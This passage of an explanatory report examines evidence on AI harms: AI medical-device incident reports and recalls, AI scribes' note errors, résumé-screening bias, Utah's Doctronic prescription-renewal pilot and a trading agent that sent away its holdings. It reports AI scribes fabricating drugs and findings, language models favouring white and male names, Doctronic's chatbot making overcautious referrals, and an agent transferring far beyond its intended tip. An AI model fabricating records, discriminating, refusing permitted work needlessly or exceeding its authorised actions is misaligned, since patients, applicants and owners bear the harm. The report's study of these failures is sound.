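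These two products may simply have many users, or manufacturers that report diligently. Many of the glucose meter reports describe user mistakes, such as inserting an expired cartridge. A patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both describe a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could be fatal if it happened again.

The classifications are unreliable too. Manufacturers labelled 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, but neither written description gave any reason to blame it. In another case, a company reported an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, but later traced the error to a human analyst.

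Every report on AI-enabled devices omitted the place of the event, 32% omitted the date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 90% omitted the place, 22% the date and 13% the occupation. The missing locations are a particular problem for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients.

In a more recent count, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on products in the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern ordinary hardware, or software errors that nobody recognised. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these cases and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the other reports on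 how the data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

### Recalls and clinical evidence

A recall is usually better evidence of a fault than a report, because the manufacturer has decided that the product needs correction or removal. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route lets a manufacturer rely on a device's similarity to an older one and does not require a prospective trial on patients. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

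Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. They combined the FDA's data with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those whose public documents did not say whether there was one.

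These differences shrank when the researchers adjusted for other device features. They estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio for devices with missing information about clinical studies was 1.39, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.84 to 3.52. Devices that combined software with hardware had a ratio of 4.45, with a range of 1.92 to 10.66. Recalls were therefore more strongly associated with hardware than with missing study information. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it may account for part of their figure of 2.8.

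Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, such as unintended use of the software. This suggests that user training and instructions matter as well as the model, although the range for this hazard ratio (0.97 to 10.71) also includes 1.

The researchers found no matching report or notice in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by product and company name, so they may have overlooked some matches. Even so, anyone who relied on these records for early warning could have missed about half of the recalled devices.

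### Failures that the form has no field for

MAUDE's categories date from a time when most devices were hardware. A broken hip implant is a malfunction in one patient, but some AI failures are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease. About 20 of them should turn out to be healthy. If 70 do, the device is badly wrong, but a doctor who sees only one of them has no malfunction to report, because an 80% estimate allows for some healthy patients.

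Devices may also be used on patients who differ from those in their training data. A model trained on younger men with obesity may gradually do worse as clinics use it on older men without obesity. The link between symptoms and disease can also change over time or from place to place. Neither change counts as an adverse event, so manufacturers have no way to report it in MAUDE. They can't use MAUDE to announce that they have retrained a model on new data, either.

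If injury reports do not identify the software version, nobody can tell whether an update made a device safer or more dangerous. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. The FDA also lets manufacturers plan some model updates in advance and make them without a new application, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

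The list of problem codes is also too limited for other devices. Between late April and late August 2026, reports to the FDA included the code for "no appropriate term available" 15,295 times and the code for a computer software problem 11,850 times, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service.

### Proposed reforms

Some proposals would make existing reports easier to find and compare. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, point out that most regulators' databases do not label AI devices and store approvals, injuries and recalls separately. If regulators labelled AI devices and linked these records, researchers would not have to match them by name, which is unreliable.

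Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each report to include the software version, the AI's output, what the user did in response, the patient group affected and, where possible, the number of uses. If TruDi's manufacturer had to publish the number of operations for each version, anyone could replace the invented figures in the table above with real ones. Companies may already have much of this information, since software can record its own use. Usage counts would be the most useful addition to the register, although they would not prove what caused an injury.

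Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on changes to the training data and to the conditions of use. Manufacturers would compare results across patient groups and check that similar patients get similar results. These reports could reveal a population shift that no individual doctor would notice. The EU already requires manufacturers to collect performance data throughout a device's life, according to the European Society of Radiology's *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*.

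Lee and colleagues suggest requiring trials on patients before clearance, or letting a clearance expire if the manufacturer does not confirm that the device works. This could catch some faults before they hurt anyone, but it would also delay useful devices.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all its products, with immediate publication, and planned to move device reports there from MAUDE by the end of May. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using MAUDE in August. The new system should be easier to search, but it does not change the duty to report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Faster publication will not supply missing dates or the denominator needed to calculate injury rates.

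More detailed reports would also need more people to read them. In early 2025 the FDA unit that assesses AI in medical imaging lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists to layoffs and departures, current and former staff told Reuters.

### Products outside the register

The duty to report applies only to medical devices, and software usually counts as one only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Companies sell most AI note-taking tools as clerical aids and most chatbots as general assistants, so the duty normally doesn't cover them. If a note-taking tool records the wrong dose, a kind of error researchers have studied in controlled tests, its developer usually has no duty to tell the FDA. A hospital can still report the error voluntarily, for instance to the network run by the patient-safety organisation ECRI.

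Whether these reporting rules cover a product depends on what it is for, not on how much harm it can do. Doctors told Reuters that many patients use chatbots to diagnose themselves, and bad advice could delay treatment for a heart attack. Yet a heart monitor's manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury. Prescribing agents could be covered or not. If the FDA does not treat Doctronic's chatbot in Utah as a device, the company has no duty under these rules to report a wrong prescription renewal, even one that puts a patient in hospital.

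## Tests of clinical note-taking and hiring tools

No injury register covers most clinical note-taking tools or hiring software, so much of the evidence about them comes from researchers' tests. Researchers give a tool a recorded consultation or an invented résumé and compare its output with what it should have produced. Because they know how many cases they tested, they can calculate an error rate, which isn't possible from MAUDE reports alone because MAUDE doesn't record how often devices are used.

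### Errors in AI-written notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and turns it into a clinical note, which a clinician should then check and sign. It only drafts a document, so it is not an AI agent. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that doctors in England use 27 different scribes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations in *One note in three*, published in August 2026. In 57 of these, UK doctors spoke to actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a research collection of US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The scribes produced 565 notes in total, including two versions of each note from one product.

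An AI model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models from different companies, one of which had also done the search, then compared each of these against the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. After this check, 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Several searches could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

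They graded 476 of the findings (77%) as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. The share is high partly because the method had already discarded most of the trivial errors.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One note listed half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The notes of ten telephone consultations included findings from physical examinations that could not have taken place. One scribe recorded a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

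In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint that immobilises the thumb, and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded the spica as the treatment given. The clinician had mentioned a spica, so a check that only looked for invented content would have missed the error. All the examples of this type of error came from that consultation, so they do not show how common it is.

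The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many clinics would have supplied the patient's name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The researchers sell tools for evaluating AI, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), so they have an interest in finding that notes need checking. However, they did not use their own products to measure the errors, and they published all 618 findings so others can check them.

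### How the reviewer's standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on how they counted. For 115 of the notes, they compared the results of different reviewers and instructions on the same 1,295 possible errors.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
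| Stricter model alone | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Less strict model alone | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Stricter model alone | Keep if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%. When a hospital compares two vendors' error rates, the difference may come more from the reviewers than from the scribes.

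Doctors' checks suggest that the lower figure leaves out many real errors. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and the two doctors judged all 13 genuine. Either the models were too strict or doctors tend to accept any suggested error. The 31% is best read as a low estimate for this set of consultations.

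The strict standard is especially likely to miss omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The models confirmed 24.6% of possible fabrications but only 6.1% of possible omissions. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier studies with human reviewers.

The auditor general of Ontario, Canada, examined tests of the 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors. Nine scribes fabricated information, 12 recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed details about patients' mental health, SmarterArticles reports. These are counts of products that failed, not of notes with errors. The tests used only two simulated conversations, according to Crooks and Liars (2026). A scribe that makes a serious mistake in one out of ten consultations would have about an 81%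 chance of completing both without one.

Neither test compared the scribes with clinicians who wrote their own notes, and studies that did have had conflicting results. Fox and colleagues cite one in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes by 18 people on every aspect of quality. They also cite a vendor's study that found fabricated content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. But *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of UK general practitioners (GPs), found that 55% of the 141 who used scribes thought the AI's notes were better than standard ones. These GPs may have been comparing them with notes they write in a hurry between appointments.

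### What doctors and patients notice

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real visits at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. In 5.3%, at least one error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

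These ratings are valuable because physicians can compare a draft with what happened in the room. But physicians could report only the errors they noticed, which were the ones they were most likely to correct. The study could not count the errors they overlooked, which would have stayed in the patient's record.

In 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 personal accounts. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes several patients who spotted mistakes that a health professional had missed. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped the word "null", so the summary reported nerve damage of the kind that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Stanciuc reports that in another case, a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor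 had neither prescribed nor discussed.

People chose whether to send Healthwatch their accounts, so the accounts show what can go wrong but not how often. Many patients would also not report a scribe's error because they would not know about it. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Some of their doctors may not have used one, but others may have done so without telling them.

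Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes the case of Rebecca Green in Australia. After kidney stone surgery in March, Green read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor saying that she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green says she has never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the claim about illegal drugs would affect her case.

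The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She could not determine how the mention of mushrooms had got into it, but thought it was a dictation or transcription error. The published facts do not prove that the scribe caused the error, though it seems the likely cause. A recording of the appointment would probably settle the question.

### From an error to an injury

An error in a draft harms a patient only if the clinician fails to correct it and someone later relies on it. At the rate found at Davis, 53 of 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error. If clinicians correct 90% of these errors, about 5 remain in patients' records, and if they correct half, about 26 remain. Some of those will harm no one, because a pharmacist notices the wrong dose or nobody uses the information again. None of these studies measured how many errors clinicians missed or how many of those hurt someone.

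Ontario officials said they knew of no harm to patients from AI scribes, which more than 5,000 doctors in the province use. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that there are no public malpractice cases tied to these tools, although clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign. This is only weak evidence of safety. If a scribe omits a drug allergy from a note and another doctor prescribes that drug a year later, neither the patient nor that doctor is likely to connect the reaction with the scribe.

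### Google's health agent and other medical advisers

In *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Nature, October 2026), Heydari, Gu and colleagues tested a research prototype from Google. One of its three AI agents writes and runs code to analyse data from fitness trackers and blood tests, another adds medical knowledge, and the third coaches the user. A separate component divides the work among them. The prototype advises people but does not treat them, so it is at the lowest of the three levels of autonomy.

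Five clinicians reviewed summaries that the medical-knowledge agent had written about 30 people's health. They judged that 83% had little or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm, and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm. If each clinician rated each summary once, the 2% would represent about three ratings, which is too few to estimate how often serious problems occur. Nobody followed the advice in the summaries, so the clinicians were judging only what might happen if someone did.

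The clinicians rated 65% of these summaries as useful or very useful, compared with 30% of those from the same Google model without the extra tools. That model belonged to the Gemini 2 family, which is now several generations old, so the rates may not apply to a product built today.

Tests of other medical chatbots give very different impressions of their safety. Researchers from the Icahn School of Medicine gave ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, imaginary cases written by clinicians. It failed to direct people to urgent care in half of the emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. When Google's chatbot AMIE took medical histories from 98 real patients, the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real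 patients* (2026) reports that the doctors corrected or added to up to six of the conversations.

These results do not necessarily conflict. The chatbots had different tasks, and written cases can include far more emergencies than a clinic sees in a day. If one patient in a hundred has an emergency, a chatbot that misses half of all emergencies still has about a 61% chance of handling 98 patients without missing an emergency. The AMIE study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

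### Identical résumés with different names

Researchers test hiring tools by changing one detail of a résumé and leaving the rest alone, which is how one applicant exposed iTutorGroup's age rule. They can detect even a small preference by repeating the comparison thousands of times. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* would struggle to find such a preference in records of applicants who differ in many ways.

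*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models ranked résumés by how closely they matched a job description. According to the University of Washington, the three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when the résumés contained only a name and a job title. People early in their careers have short résumés, so they may be especially exposed to this bias.

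A figure such as 85% measures how often a model prefers one group, but not how strongly. A tiny preference can decide nearly all of the top ten places among 100 résumés that are almost equally good, but would hardly matter if the candidates' qualifications differed widely. An employer would therefore need to test a tool on a realistic mix of applicants as well as on matched pairs.

*FAIRE* (2025) tested models by having them score résumés one at a time and rank them in batches of five. It reports noticeable differences in the scores when the résumés contained different signals of race and gender.

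Experiments in 2026 extended the method to other signals and other stages of hiring. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes a test that used 566 real résumés and varied only the applicant's attitude to AI. The researchers gave every version the same professional tone and had the sceptical applicants emphasise verification and human oversight, because a model might otherwise have marked them down for sounding hostile.

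In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates who differed only in gender or race. Job boards and staffing agencies choose which jobs to recommend to people before anyone applies. Victims of bias at this stage would find it harder to notice than a rejection, because they would never see the job.

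In all these experiments, researchers wrote the models' instructions. An employer's product may use different instructions, hide names or add its own filters, so the results show that a type of model can discriminate but don't establish that a particular employer's software does.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Employers often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects applicants. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. All the candidates were men. Four were qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

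In the first round, participants had no AI advice. In the others, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate level of bias by measuring the preferences of three real language models. The severely biased recommendations included every candidate from one racial group and none from the other.

A participant who picked mostly white candidates chose both white men and one of the other two qualified men. The study's estimates can therefore be converted into selection rates and compared with the four-fifths rule. These are the results for well-paid jobs when the AI favoured white candidates:

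| AI advice | Chance of picking mostly white candidates | White candidates selected | Other qualified candidates selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% | About 1 |
| Moderately biased | 75% | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Severely biased | 90% | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |

Without AI advice, participants treated the groups almost equally. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and the ratio fell below 0.80. They resisted severely biased advice slightly, with a ratio of 0.58 compared with the 0.50 that complete copying would have produced. Participants also followed the AI when it favoured the other group, which suggests that they were copying its advice rather than acting on their own prejudice.

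Participants followed biased recommendations 90% of the time only when the advice was most extreme, and they were members of the public. TechRepublic's headline omitted that condition and called the participants recruiters. Most had little or no experience of hiring, though experience did not noticeably change the results. Their decisions had no consequences. Professional recruiters might take more care, or less if they have hundreds of résumés to read. The researchers also excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, which removed some of the least attentive reviewers.

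The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so each recommendation looked reasonable by itself, and participants who accepted it were not simply careless. The bias was visible only in the pattern across candidates, which a recruiter who sees a few applicants at a time may never notice. The experiment does not show that an AI system's recommendation would lead people to accept a bad candidate.

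According to Wilson and colleagues, earlier experiments, including *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), had inconsistent results on whether people increase or reduce an AI system's bias. Their own study, the largest of its kind, gives good reason to doubt that human review alone prevents discrimination. Taking a test of unconscious bias first seemed to help a little, raising the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by up to 13%. An employer could also look for the pattern directly by comparing the selection rates of different groups over several months.

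### Whether clinicians correct the notes they sign

Fox and colleagues explain that Britain's medicines regulator does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. This exemption depends on the clinician catching the scribe's errors. Clinicians can do this more easily than recruiters can, because a false statement in a note can be checked against the conversation, but they have to read the note closely and remember what the patient said.

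At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and the median change was 9% of the words. They may still have read the unedited notes, because a correct draft needs no editing. Review clearly failed in two individual cases, though these can't show how often it fails. Green's urologist sent the letter with the false claim about drugs. Fortune (2025) reported that an NHS practice let an AI tool's false diagnosis into a patient's record, although the rules required a clinician to review the tool's output first.

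Automated checks could help, but they are weakest at finding missing information, which clinicians may also struggle to notice. In a related study by Fox and colleagues, AI models were fairly good at detecting added or altered information in a note, but ordinary checks for missing information did little better than chance. The most sensitive method found 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

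The researchers say the next step is to measure how many errors clinicians catch. A hospital could do this by adding known errors to the notes of simulated consultations and asking the doctors who took part to review and sign the notes. If the doctors corrected 45 of 50 wrong doses but only 20 of 50 missing allergies, the hospital would know it needed a separate check for allergies.

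## Early records of agents that prescribe, trade and recruit

AI scribes and résumé rankers are supposed to leave the last step to a person. Some newer agents take that step themselves by sending a prescription to a pharmacy or moving money. Records of what these agents have done are sparse, and many of the figures come from the companies that built the agents. One of the most complete records covers Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah.

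### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient in Utah can pay $4 to ask Doctronic's chatbot to renew one of about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic described the procedure in a proposal included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

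The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a Doctronic physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

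The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

Human review never ends completely, but in phase three no physician would look at 90–95% of renewals unless the chatbot flagged them or the patient or a pharmacist asked for a review. A patient could also finish a 30-day supply before a monthly check.

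Accounts of the pilot's phases differ. Nonalgorithmic describes phase one as covering 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, so if these are the groups, phase one would cover at least 2,250 requests. Counting by group matters because 250 patients taking a mixture of drugs might include only a handful on blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, while the agreement requires them to check every case.

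Utah made the pilot possible by promising not to enforce certain laws. For these renewals, its licensing division will not act against Doctronic for practising without a licence or for breaking some telehealth rules. It also will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Doctronic is exempt from the usual duty of telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. However, it has promised to log every decision its system makes, so an investigator should be able to reconstruct a wrong renewal. Patients keep their right to sue, and federal law still applies.

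### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). At a meeting in March, he had said he feared "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

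The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it went out, and that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. The physician review is a good answer to the board's worries about phase one, but not to its worries about the later phases.

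Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explained that the Surescripts records available to the chatbot show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but do not reliably show a patient's kidney function, blood pressure, recent pregnancy or hospital discharge notes. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in chronic disease, which most of Doctronic's patients have.

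Even so, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or speak to a physician. It argued that other ways of getting a refill rely on no more information. For example, Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency 30-day refill using only the pharmacy's records. The comparison has some force, but the office noted that a pharmacist at least meets the patient and may remember them.

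The office's other main argument, that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker. Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which require blood tests for safe use. In the same memo, the office proposed that Doctronic obtain current laboratory results before renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. By July, officials had removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

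### What 97% agreement means

Doctronic says its system agrees with human doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data the company gave the state for January to September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests in that time, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter.

That seems inconsistent with the state's results for the first five months, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Some of the 2,317 requests may have come from people who failed the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list or gave up halfway. The reason a request failed matters when judging the system, because a patient abandoning a confusing form reflects worse on it than the chatbot correctly sending a patient to a doctor.

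Fierce Healthcare reports that the company's 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician to review it or a second one approved it. In the five-month data, the first physician agreed with the recommended renewal in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case.

Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approves 91 and the second approves 6 of the remaining 9, for a total of 97. The second physician never sees the 91 already approved, so the second review can raise the company's figure but not lower it. If the second physician had reviewed those 91 too and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86 of the 100, while the company's figure would still be 97%.

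The physicians work for Doctronic, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and both physicians could reach the same wrong answer. Reviewers who see a recommendation first may also tend to accept it, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. The state has begun its own review, but it is using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

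In the nine-month data, both physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern in 13 of the reviewed renewals, or roughly 2% if physicians reviewed about 600. None of these disagreements is proof of harm. The state reported that no disagreement between the AI and a physician in the pilot's first few months had rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Still, the 13 cases are better evidence of how the AI might perform alone than the absence of injuries is. At the same rate, 100,000 renewals a year would include about 2,200 that two physicians would have questioned. Physicians checking a random 5–10% of renewals would see only about 110 to 220 of these, all after the prescriptions had gone out.

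The AI also made mistakes by being too cautious. It referred 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state's AI office said it welcomed this caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But a less cautious version would need new tests, because the results so far come from the cautious one.

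### What zero observed harms can rule out

Suppose that none of 600 renewals harmed anyone. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an event that has not occurred in *n* independent cases probably has a true rate below 3 divided by *n*.

If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so that value is close to 3/*n*, which gives the rule.

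For 600 renewals, the limit is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The AI completed slightly fewer than 600, so the actual limit is slightly higher. Zero harms would therefore be good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 50, but would fit a rate of 1 in 250 or 1 in 10,000. At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1 in 250 would harm 400 people, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would harm 10. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, Doctronic would need about 30,000 renewals with no harms.

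This calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm from a renewal only if it "becomes aware" of the harm, which is much less demanding than contacting every patient. Someone who bleeds after a renewal may go to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic, and the company may not find out. The table uses invented shares to show how the limit changes if the company learns of only some harms.

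| Share of harms that the company learns of | Highest harm rate compatible with no reports in 600 renewals |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 200 |
| Half | 1 in 100 |
| One in ten | 1 in 20 |

Some harms may also not have had time to appear. A patient who received a 90-day supply in September was still taking it when the data ended. The 600 renewals also went to fewer than 600 patients, since Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the renewals went to 300 people, the limit would be 1 in 100 per person.

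The biggest problem is that, seven months into the pilot, a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. For at least most of the nine months, the safety record therefore reflects the work of both the AI and a physician, so it provides almost no direct evidence about phase three.

A more convincing study would contact every patient 90 days after a renewal, or check their hospital and pharmacy records, and do the same for similar patients whose own doctors renewed the prescription. The comparison is necessary because some people on blood thinners bleed however good their care is. The two groups would have to be similar because patients who choose a chatbot may be healthier than average, or may have no regular doctor. The state's AI office lists this unknown self-selection as a reason nobody can yet judge the pilot's safety with confidence.

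Such a study could also measure benefits. Doctronic's founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because 125,000 Americans die each year after not taking their medicines as prescribed (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, including cost and a lack of refills. Quick renewals could plausibly prevent some of these deaths. But about three months into the pilot, the state had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as the convenience of all-night service in several languages.

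Utah also had little evidence before the launch. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the company's own scientists found that the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills first.

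In October, Utah went beyond renewals and authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026)). A renewal starts from another clinician's decision, so the results from Doctronic's pilot would be weak evidence about first prescriptions even if they were complete.

### The trading agent that gave away its holdings

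On February 22, 2026, within three days of going live, an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but instead sent everything it had, which it valued at about $250,000. An OpenAI employee had built the agent, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

The owner's real loss could have been well below $250,000. The holdings were supposedly worth five times the starting money, but the market price of a cryptocurrency can overstate what an owner would get by selling a large amount at once.

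Finder attributes the transfer to the agent misreading a plain-language instruction. But the agent could also have confused two units, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022, or used a wrong figure for its own balance. The activity log could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent wrote "send $5" in its reasoning and then entered its whole balance, it made an execution error. If its reasoning valued the whole balance at $5, it misunderstood the amount, perhaps because a tool had given it bad data.

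A limit on transfers would have contained the loss in any of these cases. If the wallet's software had refused to send more than $500 at a time, that transfer could have lost at most 0.2% of the $250,000. The developer would also have needed a daily limit, because 500 transfers of $500 would still have emptied the wallet. Such limits have to be in ordinary code that the agent cannot change. Telling an agent to make no mistakes is not a safeguard, because the same model would have to notice its own mistakes. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit in 2012, but it failed because it was not connected to the router.

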